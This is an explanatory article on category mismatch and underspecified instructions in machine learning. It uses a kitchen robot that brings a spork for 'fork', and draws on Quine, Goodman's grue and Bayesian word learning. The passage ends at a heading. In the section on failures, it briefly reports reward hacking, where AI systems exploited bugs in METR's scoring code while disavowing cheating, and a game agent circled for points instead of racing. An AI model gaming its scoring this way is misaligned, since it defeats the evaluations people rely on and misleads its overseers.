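# Ambiguous Instructions and Mismatched Categories in Machine Learning

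## What an instruction leaves open

Machine learning builds computer systems from examples and feedback instead of rules written by a programmer. Many of these systems, including chatbots, coding assistants and household robots, now take instructions in ordinary language. The system is called the learner, and its supervisor is the person or group whose instructions, examples or rewards it learned from. A category is the set of things that either of them treats as falling under a word. An instruction works only if its words cover the same things for the learner as for the person who gives it. When they do not, the two have a category mismatch. For example, a learner whose category for "fork" includes spoons can carry out "bring the fork" just as it learned to and bring a spoon.

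### A table with four things on it

Suppose a kitchen robot learns the instruction "bring the fork" at one table, which holds a fork, a spoon, a cup and a bowl. With practice it brings the fork every time, and its supervisor concludes that it knows what a fork is. By "fork" she means a utensil with long tines for spearing food, but the robot grasps any object that has a handle with prongs of any length at the end. Only one object on that table fits either category, so every delivery is correct under both.

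One evening the fork is in the dishwasher and the table holds a spork, which is a spoon with short prongs cut into its tip. The supervisor says "bring the fork" and expects to hear that there isn't one. The robot brings the spork. Write S for the supervisor's category, L for the learner's, and T for the objects present in training. All that the practice runs established is that S and L agree within T:

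S ∩ T = L ∩ T = {fork}

The supervisor concluded from this that S and L were the same set everywhere, which does not follow. S and L could also have differed more. If the fork had always been to the left of the bowl, the robot might have learned to fetch whatever utensil was there, and it would then have brought her a spoon if the table had been set with a spoon in that place.

### Ambiguous, vague or underspecified

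Sometimes the order itself is the problem. In everyday speech, people call almost any unclear order "ambiguous", but philosophers and linguists reserve the word for an expression with two or more distinct meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as an example. In the kitchen, "bring the silver" is ambiguous. If "silver" means cutlery, the robot should bring the stainless steel fork, but if it means the metal, the robot should bring the silver bowl and leave the fork.

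A vague word, such as "bald", has borderline cases that its meaning does not settle. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and Vagueness*, treats vagueness as uncertainty about what a particular term means, and ambiguity as a separate kind of uncertainty. The spork is a borderline case between a spoon and a fork. If someone cuts the notches in a spoon one millimetre deeper each day, no single day turns it into a fork. The robot in the story above was wrong because its supervisor had a firm view about sporks. Many people have no such view, and if one of them had given the instruction, there would have been no correct answer for the robot to miss.

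Underspecification is different again, because the words can be clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says she is going to visit "one of my sisters". She has used no ambiguous word, but she hasn't told anyone where she is going. Likewise, "bring a fork" has one meaning in a kitchen with a clean fork in the drawer and a used one by the sink. Both are clearly forks, but the supervisor wanted a clean one and didn't convey that.

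AI researchers do not always keep to these terms. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of orders for a kitchen robot, each pairing a complete order with an "ambiguous" one. It calls an order ambiguous if some step of the plan allows several choices, given the objects in the room, and a wrong choice could have bad consequences. One order is for coffee in "a mug" when a ceramic and a glass mug are both present. That order is underspecified. Underspecification depends on the room as much as on the sentence, since "pick up the cup" is complete when there is only one cup.

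Ivanova and colleagues' way of sorting the orders is still useful because it is based on what the robot should do. In 42% of the pairs, the missing detail is a personal preference, and the robot should ask. In 42.5%, common sense should supply it (bread goes in the toaster), and in 15.5% the choice affects safety, such as which plate can go in a microwave. They want fewer questions in these last two groups, though they are more willing to accept an obvious question when safety is at stake. They rely on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers leave out what they can expect the listener to fill in, so a person shouldn't have to tell the robot to wash the vegetables for a salad.

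*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. The study used 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), and each prompt omitted half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements but 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a warning about the weather. The models' behavior also varied from prompt to prompt more than twice as much on omitted requirements as on stated ones. The success rates have probably risen since, because the models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) are well behind today's and the strongest of them guessed best. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem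 either, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the list of stated requirements grew.

Models often respond consistently to instructions that are missing details. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on programming tasks with details removed, collecting ten programs for each. On the underspecified version of MBPP, a standard set of short programming problems, all ten programs behaved indistinguishably for between 50.3% and 73.0% of tasks, depending on the setup. On those tasks, the models had settled on one reading, and a user comparing the programs would have had no hint that there were others.

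### Instruction and intention

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends. He calls the difference the "instruction-intention gap". King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Similarly, an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel thinks closing the gap may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture that lets people understand what a term implies. He does not treat intention as the final standard, since people can intend foolish or harmful things, but it is adequate for a request such as fetching cutlery.

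The robot with the spork is hard to place on either side of that line, because it disobeyed the instruction as the supervisor uses the words but obeyed it according to its own category. Training it to serve her intention would not be enough, because it would use the same category to estimate what she intends and would conclude that she wants something with prongs. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue from cases like this that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can hope to align their values. (A concept is whatever inside an agent sorts things into categories.) They give the example of a young child and an adult dividing juice between a tall glass and a short one. The child believes that the taller glass holds more, so the two may fail to agree on a fair split even if both want one.

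"Before" may be too strong. A robot that gave weight to its supervisor's intention and was unsure about the spork could ask her, and correct its category as it worked. But it would have to be unsure in the first place, and the coding models above often showed no sign of doubt.

### Right category, wrong result

To the person at the table, two other failures look just like a category mismatch. The robot may have the right category but lack the skill, so the fork slips from its gripper and it comes back with the spoon. *VideoGameBench* (2025) records a case in which Llama 4 Maverick, playing a video game, wrote that it should go down to the door and leave the room. It had earlier noted that the door was to the bottom-left, but it pressed "down" repeatedly without lining its character up with the door and stayed stuck on the same screen.

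*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this the "knowing-doing gap". Gemma2 27B, a Google language model, was asked to calculate the quantities for a standard rule for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, and then to act on them. The model's rationales were correct 89% of the time, but it could not reliably make the matching choice.

The other possibility is that the robot has both the category and the skill but does something else. If a camera awards points for any metal object that reaches the supervisor, the robot gets as many points for fetching the nearer spoon as for fetching the fork. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the research organization METR, describes AI systems that exploited bugs in its scoring code instead of solving the problems METR had set. When asked, the systems showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating, so explaining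 the task better would have done little to prevent it.

A simple check is to ask the robot to point to the fork. If it points correctly and then brings the spoon, its category was probably fine, at least for that table. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a more careful check on language models moving through small grid worlds drawn in text. It estimated what each agent had registered about its situation, using both the agent's reports and its internal activity, and separately estimated how the agent valued the available actions. The paper concludes that some failures came from the step between information and action, not from missing information. It also cautions that these measurements cannot by themselves identify the cause of each failure, and a single wrong delivery is much weaker evidence than they are.

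### Training supplies cases

The robot's category came from its training. The robot contains a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. In supervised learning, people supply the right outputs. For example, the network receives a photograph and produces a score for each possible label, and a program compares the scores with the label a person attached. The program then adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over many photographs. For a robot arm, the input can be a camera image and the words "bring the fork", and the right output is the movement a person made when steering the arm through the task.

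In reinforcement learning, the robot gets a score instead of the right answer. It tries movements, and a person or a program scores them, say 1 if the fork arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes the movements that came before a 1 more likely. A score gives the robot less information than a demonstration would, because a 1 marks the delivery as good without showing whether the prongs, the shine or the place on the table made it good.

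Neither procedure, as described, gives the network a definition. "Fork" starts as an arbitrary label, and a supervisor who used "item 7" instead throughout would get much the same robot. A system also trained on text will have processed many definitions of "fork", but a definition relates words to other words, such as "tines" and "spear". The system must still learn which shapes in a camera image are tines. This link between words and things is called grounding, and the system learns it from more examples, such as captioned photographs or demonstrations.

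### Quine's rabbit

Long before anyone trained a robot this way, philosophers asked how much a set of cases can settle. The classic treatment is in W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagines a linguist working without an interpreter among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

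To test the guess, the linguist says "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. Listening alone is not enough, because speakers volunteer one remark at a time. If the language had separate words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit", listening would not show that all three can fit the same creature. Before asking, the linguist must work out which reply means yes, perhaps by repeating the speaker's own remarks back and seeing which reply they usually get.

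Suppose the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" in just those situations in which an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?". The linguist has then matched two one-word sentences, but Quine denies that this shows that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. It might refer to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, to rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit, or to the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are all of these, so the speaker's answers would be the same in every case.

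Pointing does not help, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a stage of a rabbit and at an attached part of one. The linguist could point twice and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" But the linguist also had to guess which local expression means "is the same as". If the linguist instead translates "gavagai" as "attached rabbit part" and that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", every answer still fits.

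Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about how the word divides up its reference. Williams (2008) recounts in *Gavagai again* that Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor later offered counterexamples and Crispin Wright suggested a repair, so the strong claim remains in dispute. The kitchen robot example does not depend on it. If the robot took "fork" to mean attached fork parts, the supervisor would still get a whole fork every time. Her trouble comes from rival interpretations that agree on the cases so far but differ on a later one, as hers and the robot's did on the spork. Evidence can rule those out, if someone thinks to supply it.

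Quine's linguist arrives at "rabbit" by assuming that the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for whole rabbits and none for rabbit stages. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) develops this idea, showing that a learner facing infinitely many candidate meanings can still learn words if it ranks some as more plausible than others, and calculating how weak the ranking can be. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) connects the rabbit example to machine learning, which also gets from words to things through examples and statistics, without rules. A network's design and earlier training give it a ranking too, but they don't guarantee that it ranks "utensil for spearing food" above "handle with prongs".

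## How a category is inferred from examples

Simple counting shows how much depends on that ranking. Suppose a house contains N objects and a category can be any set of them. Each object is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2^N possible categories. The supervisor now labels m of the objects, each as "fork" or "not a fork". Every label rules out half of the categories that were left, and when she has finished, this many still fit all her labels:

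2^(N−m)

With 20 objects and 8 labels, 4,096 categories remain, and with 100 objects and 50 labels, more than a quadrillion do. Half of the remaining categories contain any given object she has not labelled. For each one that contains the spork, for example, there is another that is the same except that it lacks the spork. A learner that relied on the labels alone and treated all the remaining categories alike would therefore have to guess at random about every new object, however many labels it had received. The labels leave a single category only when she has labelled everything in the house, and the learner then has nothing left to predict.

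Most of these categories are absurd, such as the one containing the fork, the kettle and the left-hand curtain. People never consider such a set, but the labels do not exclude it, so a learner needs some other reason to reject it.

### Why a learner needs a bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias, in a passage Gordon and desJardins quote, as anything that leads a learner to choose one generalization over another, apart from strict consistency with the examples. The usual term is now inductive bias. It implies no prejudice or error, since a learner without one could only guess about new examples. Some of a neural network's bias, including the order in which it learns distinctions, comes from the procedure that adjusts its numbers.

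A bias can also make the right category impossible to learn. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) points out that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts cannot learn a concept that the language cannot express. If a robot could describe objects only by their material and by whether they had prongs, a steel spork and a steel fork would have the same description. The robot could not learn the difference from any number of labelled sporks until someone added prong length to the language.

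The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem, using the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and has been examined before a certain time t, or if it is blue and has not been examined before t. Every green emerald examined before t is therefore also grue. The evidence for "all emeralds are green" is the same as the evidence for "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colors for the first emerald examined after t. "Whatever is to the left of the bowl" is the same kind of category as grue.

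The definition of "grue" mentions a time, which can make it look like a cheat, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a reply that doesn't assume green is the more natural category, based on comparing two ways of guessing. One guesser says "all green" until a blue emerald turns up. The other always says that every emerald after the latest one will be blue. If all emeralds are green, the second guesser never arrives at the truth. If they are grue for some time t, the first guesser sees a blue emerald at t, switches, and is right from then on. The first method therefore reaches the truth in either case.

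That result depends on the list of possibilities, and for some other lists the same reasoning favours guessing "grue". It also guarantees success only in the long run, and the guesser never knows whether the current answer is the final one. The kitchen robot could drop the guess "handle with prongs" in this way, but only after it had brought the spork and its supervisor had objected.

### Small categories and large ones

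People do much better than this with a new word, often learning it from one or two examples without being told what it does not cover. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explained this by supposing that learners weigh candidate categories by probability instead of just ruling them out. The learner starts with a prior probability for each category, which is how plausible it is as the meaning of a word before any examples. After seeing examples, the learner multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability of getting those examples if that category were the right one. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the new probabilities.

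The likelihood depends on how the examples came about. Suppose that a teacher picks them at random from the category. If a category h contains |h| objects, each has a chance of 1/|h| of being picked, and n independent picks have the likelihood

(1/|h|)^n

as long as every example belongs to h. If any example falls outside h, the likelihood is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. A small category that contains all the examples gets more credit than a large one, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

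Suppose a kitchen has 60 utensils, of which 30 are metal cutlery, and 10 of those have tines. A learner considers only three meanings for "fork", which are metal cutlery with tines, metal cutlery, and any utensil, and gives them equal priors. If the supervisor holds up one fork, the likelihoods are 1/10, 1/30 and 1/60, a ratio of 6:2:1, so the narrowest category has a posterior probability of 6/9, or 0.67. If she holds up three forks, the likelihoods are 1/1,000, 1/27,000 and 1/216,000, a ratio of 216:8:1, and the probability rises to 216/225, or 0.96.

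| Candidate meaning of "fork" | Objects | After one fork | After three forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tined utensils | 10 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Metal cutlery | 30 | 0.22 | 0.036 |
| All utensils | 60 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

To decide whether a new object is a "fork", the learner adds up the probabilities of the categories that contain it. A metal spoon belongs to the two larger categories, so the probability that it counts as a fork is 0.33 after one example and 0.04 after three. The three example forks don't rule out any of the three categories. But if "fork" meant any utensil, the chance that three random picks all had tines would be only 1 in 216. Xu and Tenenbaum call this a suspicious coincidence.

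A learner needs a suitable prior as well as the size principle. If it gave every possible set of objects the same prior probability, it would always favor the set containing only the examples. In this kitchen, it would favor the set of three forks the supervisor held up over the set of ten tined utensils by 37 to 1, and it would not call a fourth fork a fork. Xu and Tenenbaum conclude that a learner can generalize only if its prior puts most of the probability on relatively few categories.

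### When more examples do not help

In the kitchen above, the wrong categories were all larger than the right one. Now suppose that ten pieces of the metal cutlery, some forks and some spoons, have blue handles, and that the supervisor always happens to pick up a blue-handled fork. "Blue-handled things" is now a fourth candidate. It contains every example and has ten members, the same number as "tined utensils". Both categories have the likelihood (1/10)^n, so more examples of this kind don't favor either one.

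With four equal priors, each of these two small categories has a probability of 0.40 after one example and 0.49 after three. Further examples bring both closer to one half, because more forks nearly rule out the large categories but leave the two small ones equally probable. The probability that a blue-handled spoon counts as a fork falls from 0.60 after one example to 0.51 after three, and it never goes below one half.

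The blue handle is a confound, a feature that appears with the intended one in every training example, so the learner cannot tell from the examples which one is meant. The problem is worse if the confounded category is smaller than the intended one. If only five pieces had blue handles, the size principle would favour "blue-handled things" by 8 to 1 after three examples and by 1,024 to 1 after ten, so adding examples would make the learner more certain of the wrong meaning.

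One example of a different kind settles which meaning she intends. If she holds up a fork with a plain handle, the likelihood of "blue-handled things" drops to zero. A blue-handled spoon labeled "not a fork" would also work, or the learner could ask her to choose between the two meanings.

### Three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle by asking people to help a puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke a foreign language, pick out objects. In the first experiment, 22 students from MIT and Stanford saw either one or three photographs labeled with a made-up name such as "fep", then chose the other feps from 24 test pictures. The photographs might show one Dalmatian, three Dalmatians, three different kinds of dog or three different animals. Similar sets showed vegetables and vehicles.

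After seeing one Dalmatian, the students usually extended the word to other dogs. After seeing three, they mostly did not, although every meaning that fitted one Dalmatian also fitted three. In both cases, they extended the word to other Dalmatians about 95% of the time.

Two more experiments, each with 36 three- and four-year-olds, used toys. In one, the children chose freely from all 24 test objects. The results were in the same direction but noisier, and many children picked only a few toys. In the other, the experimenter held up ten objects in turn and asked about each, which gave clearer answers. The table shows how often people extended the word, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles, with dogs as the example.

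| Examples of the new word | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | about 6% | 0% |
| Three breeds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

In the experiment with children, the experimenter named a single example three times, so the children heard the word as often as those who saw three objects. They still generalized more widely from the single object, apparently because they counted objects rather than namings. If so, for the kitchen robot, a hundred deliveries of the same fork would amount to about one example of a fork. Xu and Tenenbaum also argue that a learner that tracks only how often features and words occur together cannot detect the coincidence, because "dog" and "Dalmatian" both accompany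 the word every time.

The effect is contested. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning words in space and time*, attributed it to attention and memory. On their account, people compare three Dalmatians shown side by side and so remember what the dogs have in common. When Spencer and colleagues showed the pictures one at a time, the effect reversed. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Bayesian noun generalization in 3- to 5-year-old children*, challenged the Bayesian account for young children and examined how the children's prior knowledge affected the results. But Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, an unpublished study of 511 people, found the original effect whether the pictures were shown together or in sequence. They also found it when the three pictures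 were identical, which is slightly hard to reconcile with the idea that people count distinct objects.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, did the most to resolve this. They ran 12 experiments with 50 adults each, varying the timing, the order of the trials and two other details in which the earlier studies had differed. Only the order made a reliable difference. The effect was large (1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations) in all six experiments where the trials with one example came first, and absent or slightly reversed where the trials with three examples came first. Lewis and Frank think that people who had already seen three Dalmatians still had them in mind when they saw the single one, and so kept to the narrow meaning. This explanation is compatible with the size principle, but it means that n in the formula is the number of examples the learner takes into account, which may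 differ from the number on the screen.

The formula also assumes that someone who knows the category picked the examples from it. People seem to consider how examples were chosen. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated an experiment in which learners generalized more narrowly when the example came from a knowledgeable teacher than when it came from a source without that knowledge. Across five studies, they found the same difference, though it was smaller than in the original. The kitchen supervisor knew what a fork was, but she used the one she had rather than choosing from among all forks. A learner that treated it as a random pick would give too much weight to its blue handle.

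A speaker can also state how far a generalization should go. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) studied vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. They told the models that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an unfamiliar property, then asked whether a particular bear had it. The two models that passed preliminary tests extended the property most readily after "all bears" and least readily after "some bears". Four-year-olds show the same order. So "all things with long tines are forks" could partly replace a wider set of examples, provided the learner has already connected "long tines" with the right shapes.

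### What similarity leaves out

A simpler explanation of the Dalmatian case is that people extend a word to whatever looks like its examples. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, tested this on Lewis and Frank's data, in which 520 people made 172,800 decisions about whether a new word applied to a picture. For each decision, Vera measured the distance between the test picture and the average of the examples. To do this, Vera used image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers so that distances between pictures can be calculated. Vera tested eight trained encoders, one untrained network with random weights, and a comparison of raw pixels.

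Similarity partly predicted how people extended the word. Among pictures from the right domain (animals, if the examples were animals), people extended the word less often to pictures more distant from the examples. This held for all eight trained encoders and for the untrained network, so the encoders' training cannot be the whole reason. The result is less secure than this suggests, because three of the eight trained encoders no longer gave a clear result when Vera let the effect of distance vary from picture to picture.

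The mix of examples mattered far more. After three examples of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, people extended the word to more remote members of the domain, such as a turtle, only 1.1% of the time. After three different animals, they did so 77.5% of the time. In the encoder that Vera used as the main reference, the average distance from the examples to the pictures of these remote members hardly changed, from 0.892 to 0.845. Distances to the individual examples did not explain the jump either. People apparently inferred from the three different animals how broad the word was meant to be, as the size principle predicts.

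Vera also built simple artificial learners on top of the encoders and gave them the same pictures. After three varied examples, each learner accepted a new picture if it was at least as typical of the group as the least typical example. Two of the learners accepted 10 of the 12 pictures that belonged to the right domains. Of the 48 pairings of a word with a picture from a wrong domain, one accepted none and the other accepted 20. A supervisor who taught an animal word and then tested them only on animals would have had little reason to expect this.

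People gave a photograph of a turtle the animal word in 431 of 600 sessions and the vehicle word in one. The learner that made 20 mistakes gave the turtle both words, and the other learner gave it neither. Vera designed this exploratory comparison after the human results were known, and it rests on very few decisions per learner. The learners are also much simpler than a robot trained to follow instructions, but they show that two systems with equal scores on the intended kind of object can have quite different categories.

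The same study looked at which categories are hard to learn. Learners saw five pictures for each made-up word, then chose among three words to name new pictures. They were right 94.3% of the time when a word covered one kind of thing, 84.7% when it joined two kinds that the encoder places close together, such as cats and dogs, and only 53.0% when it joined two kinds that the encoder places far apart, such as frogs and trucks. Vera notes that this result is nearly automatic for a learner that works by distance. Still, it suggests that a supervisor who wants "fork" to cover both table forks and garden forks may have trouble if the encoder places them far apart.

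### Shape, texture and one name per thing

Children start with preferences that let them ignore most of the 2^N sets. Xu and Tenenbaum collect several classic findings. Three-year-olds took a new word to name a whole object rather than a conspicuous part of it. Two-year-olds extended a new name to objects of the same shape more readily than to objects of the same texture, size or colour. Children also tend to assume that each thing has one name, so a new word probably belongs to something they cannot yet name. They can also use explicit contrasts: when an adult asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one", many children worked out that "chromium" meant the olive green of the other tray, and about half still remembered the word five weeks later.

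At least some human preferences seem to be learned. Adults who were taught a new word with a single Dalmatian as the example applied it to other dogs much more often than children did, and Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned a convention about which level of category people usually name. Perry, Yoshida and colleagues reviewed three decades of research on the shape bias and argue that a single replication cannot settle such questions and that researchers need to combine studies with different procedures.

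Shared words may make people's categories more alike. In *Mind Melds*, Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan had students match unfamiliar shapes while hearing either a nonsense name for each kind ("talp" or "gek") or white noise. Afterwards, the students who had heard the names sorted the shapes into more distinct groups, and their arrangements were more alike. Similarly, people may agree on what counts as a fork partly because they have heard the word all their lives.

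A network has these preferences only if its design or its data supply them. In ordinary image training, the label "fork" applies to the whole photograph, including the table and the hand holding the fork, so nothing in the training indicates that the word names a whole object. Many learning models do have a counterpart to the assumption of one name per thing. Xu and Tenenbaum observe that these models treat an example of one word as a counterexample to every other word. This helps to separate forks from spoons, but it hinders learning when one object should have several names. A Dalmatian, for example, is also a dog and an animal.

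The best-known difference between people and image networks concerns texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always called it a cat. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, more often classified such pictures by texture. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained a network on versions of the photographs with scrambled textures, it relied mainly on shape, so the original training data were at least partly responsible for the texture bias. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a much larger network classified by shape in 87% of these conflicts, compared with about 96% for people. The 2019 finding is therefore a poor description of image networks in general, but it is still a good example of a bias that ordinary accuracy scores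 had not revealed.

More recent models still have the most trouble with things that resemble each other. Padmanabhan and colleagues asked ten small vision-language models whether a named thing was in a picture. They used five pictures for each of 1,222 categories and counted a category as correct only if the model got all five right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model overall, got 93.3% of categories right when the named thing was present, 97.5% when the question named a random absent thing, and only 77.5% when it named an absent thing that people judge similar to the one in the picture. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, got only 26.6% right on those similar things. The largest of the ten models is far smaller than today's leading systems, so these figures are better evidence of where errors tend to occur than of how common they are now.

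### The spoon and the rake

Which wrong object the robot brings depends on the feature it uses to define the category. It may bring a spoon instead of a fork if that feature is material, size, place on the table or use at meals, since forks and spoons share all of these. A fork and a rake have little in common except a long handle with prongs at the end, so the robot may bring a rake if it relies on that shape.

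| What decides the category | Likely to count as a "fork" | Likely to be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Polished metal | Steel spoon | Plastic fork |
| Rough outline and size | Spoon | Garden fork |
| Prongs on a handle, at any size | Rake, spork | Spoon |
| Use at meals | Spoon, chopsticks | Rake |

A strong preference for texture would therefore lead a learner to choose the spoon. A preference for shape does not always prevent this, because at low resolution the gaps between the tines may disappear, leaving a handle with a wide end. If the tines are visible and size doesn't matter, a preference for shape leads to the rake. The two-year-olds who favoured shape over size might make that mistake too, though it partly matches English usage, in which a large tined garden tool is also called a fork.

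The supervisor therefore needs different examples to correct different mistakes. A steel spoon labeled "not a fork" would correct a robot that identifies forks by metal, but not the robot in the kitchen story, which identifies them by prongs on a handle and already excludes spoons. That robot needs a labeled example of a rake or a spork, but its supervisor has no reason to provide one while the robot keeps bringing the fork.

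## Early training and what a command becomes attached to

When the supervisor rewards the kitchen robot for bringing the fork, the command becomes attached to whatever category the robot has at the time. Early in training, the robot may distinguish cutlery from dishes but not forks from spoons, in which case "fork" can't mean anything narrower to it than "cutlery". Neural networks tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, so this could happen to any command taught early enough.

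### Broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained this order by solving the equations that describe learning in a very simple network. Given an item, such as a canary, the network predicts its features, such as "can fly". Training adjusts two layers of weights, the numbers that turn the item into a prediction. The network is linear, meaning it only multiplies by its weights and adds.

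Suppose the network is learning about four kitchen items. All four share one feature, each pair shares another, and each item has one of its own.

| Feature | Fork | Spoon | Cup | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs in the kitchen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is cutlery | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is a vessel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has tines | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scoops | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is for drinking from | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
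| Is wide and open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits this table into patterns, most of which are contrasts between items. The strength of a pattern is its singular value, s. For cutlery against vessels, the fork and the spoon each have a weight of +½, and the cup and the bowl each have a weight of −½. Adding up the weights of the items that have each feature gives 0 for the feature that all four share, +1 and −1 for the two pair features, and +½ or −½ for each of the four individual features. The squares of these totals add up to 3, and s is the square root of that sum, √3. For fork against spoon, the weights are +1/√2 and −1/√2, the squares add up to 1, and s is 1.

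If every pattern starts with a small strength ε, the network learns each one almost completely in the time

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the overall pace of learning. The logarithm changes slowly, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s. With ε = 0.001, the four patterns take these times:

| Pattern | Singular value | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 3.0τ |
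| Cutlery against vessels | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 4.3τ |
| Fork against spoon | 1 | 6.9τ |
| Cup against bowl | 1 | 6.9τ |

The network separates cutlery from vessels well before it separates forks from spoons because it has two layers. Each layer's weights grow in proportion to the other's, so a pattern grows exponentially, at a rate set by s. A network with only one layer would learn all four patterns at about the same time.

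Between two stages, the network can make predictions that nothing in its training supports. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, a network learning about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose predicts for a while that the salmon can fly, because it has separated animals from plants but not yet fish from birds. With the kitchen items, the network's prediction that a spoon has tines rises to 0.38, on a scale where 1 is a confident yes, and then falls to 0. Children make similar mistakes, such as saying that worms have bones.

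Some distinctions are too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues calculated when a category stands out from random variation in the data. In one of their cases, with 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, a category of 40 objects that tend to share 40 features is just large enough to stand out. By the same formula, a category of 30 objects and 30 features would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

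The solution assumes that the network is linear, that its weights start out very small, and that the inputs for different items are unrelated. Real networks are not linear, and camera images violate the last assumption. A fork looks a lot like a spoon, which would probably delay their separation. The model also doesn't fully match how people learn names. People learn middle-level names such as "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin", but for a hierarchy like the one in the kitchen, the model always learns the broadest distinction first. Saxe and colleagues gave the middle level an advantage by making the groups at that level very different from each other. They also point out that naming experiments usually involve older children and adults, who may have learned the broad distinctions long before.

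Some evidence suggests that language models learn in the same order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) links larger singular values to faster learning in models that predict the next word. Its results on a simplified collection of short stories fit the idea that a model separates verbs from other words before it separates tenses. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) tracked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, throughout its training. The model separated classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, before it gradually learned how individual verbs behave. Both findings concern grammatical classes, so they are only indirect evidence about forks and spoons.

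### Teaching the command too early

Saxe and colleagues also worked out what happens when a network learns a new property of one familiar item. Suppose the property is "bring this when told 'fork'", the supervisor teaches it with the fork alone, and only the weights leading to the new property change. The network then extends the property to other items according to how similar its internal descriptions of them are. If h is the list of numbers by which the network represents an item, the response to item j after training on item i is

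(h_j · h_i) / (h_i · h_i)

which is 1 for the fork itself. The dot means that corresponding numbers are multiplied and the results added up. Early in training, the representations of the fork and the spoon are nearly the same, so the spoon gets nearly the same response. The formula gives these values for the kitchen items:

| When the supervisor teaches the command | Fork–spoon distinction learned so far | Response to the spoon | Response to the cup |
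|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5τ | 2% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 2.5τ | 13% | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 4τ | 75% | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 7τ | nearly 100% | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Suppose the robot brings the object with the strongest response, as long as that response is above 0.5. If the fork is on the table, the robot brings it no matter when it learned the command. If the fork is in the dishwasher, a robot that learned the command at 2.5τ brings the spoon, while one that had the same lesson at 7τ brings nothing.

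A coarse category learned early in training can still resemble a human one. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared image networks trained to sort pictures into 8 classes with networks trained on 1,000. The coarsely trained networks matched human judgments of similarity better for over 80% of the concepts tested. But people also judge forks and spoons to be similar, so a system using a network that matches those judgments well can still bring a spoon when asked for a fork.

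### When the category splits

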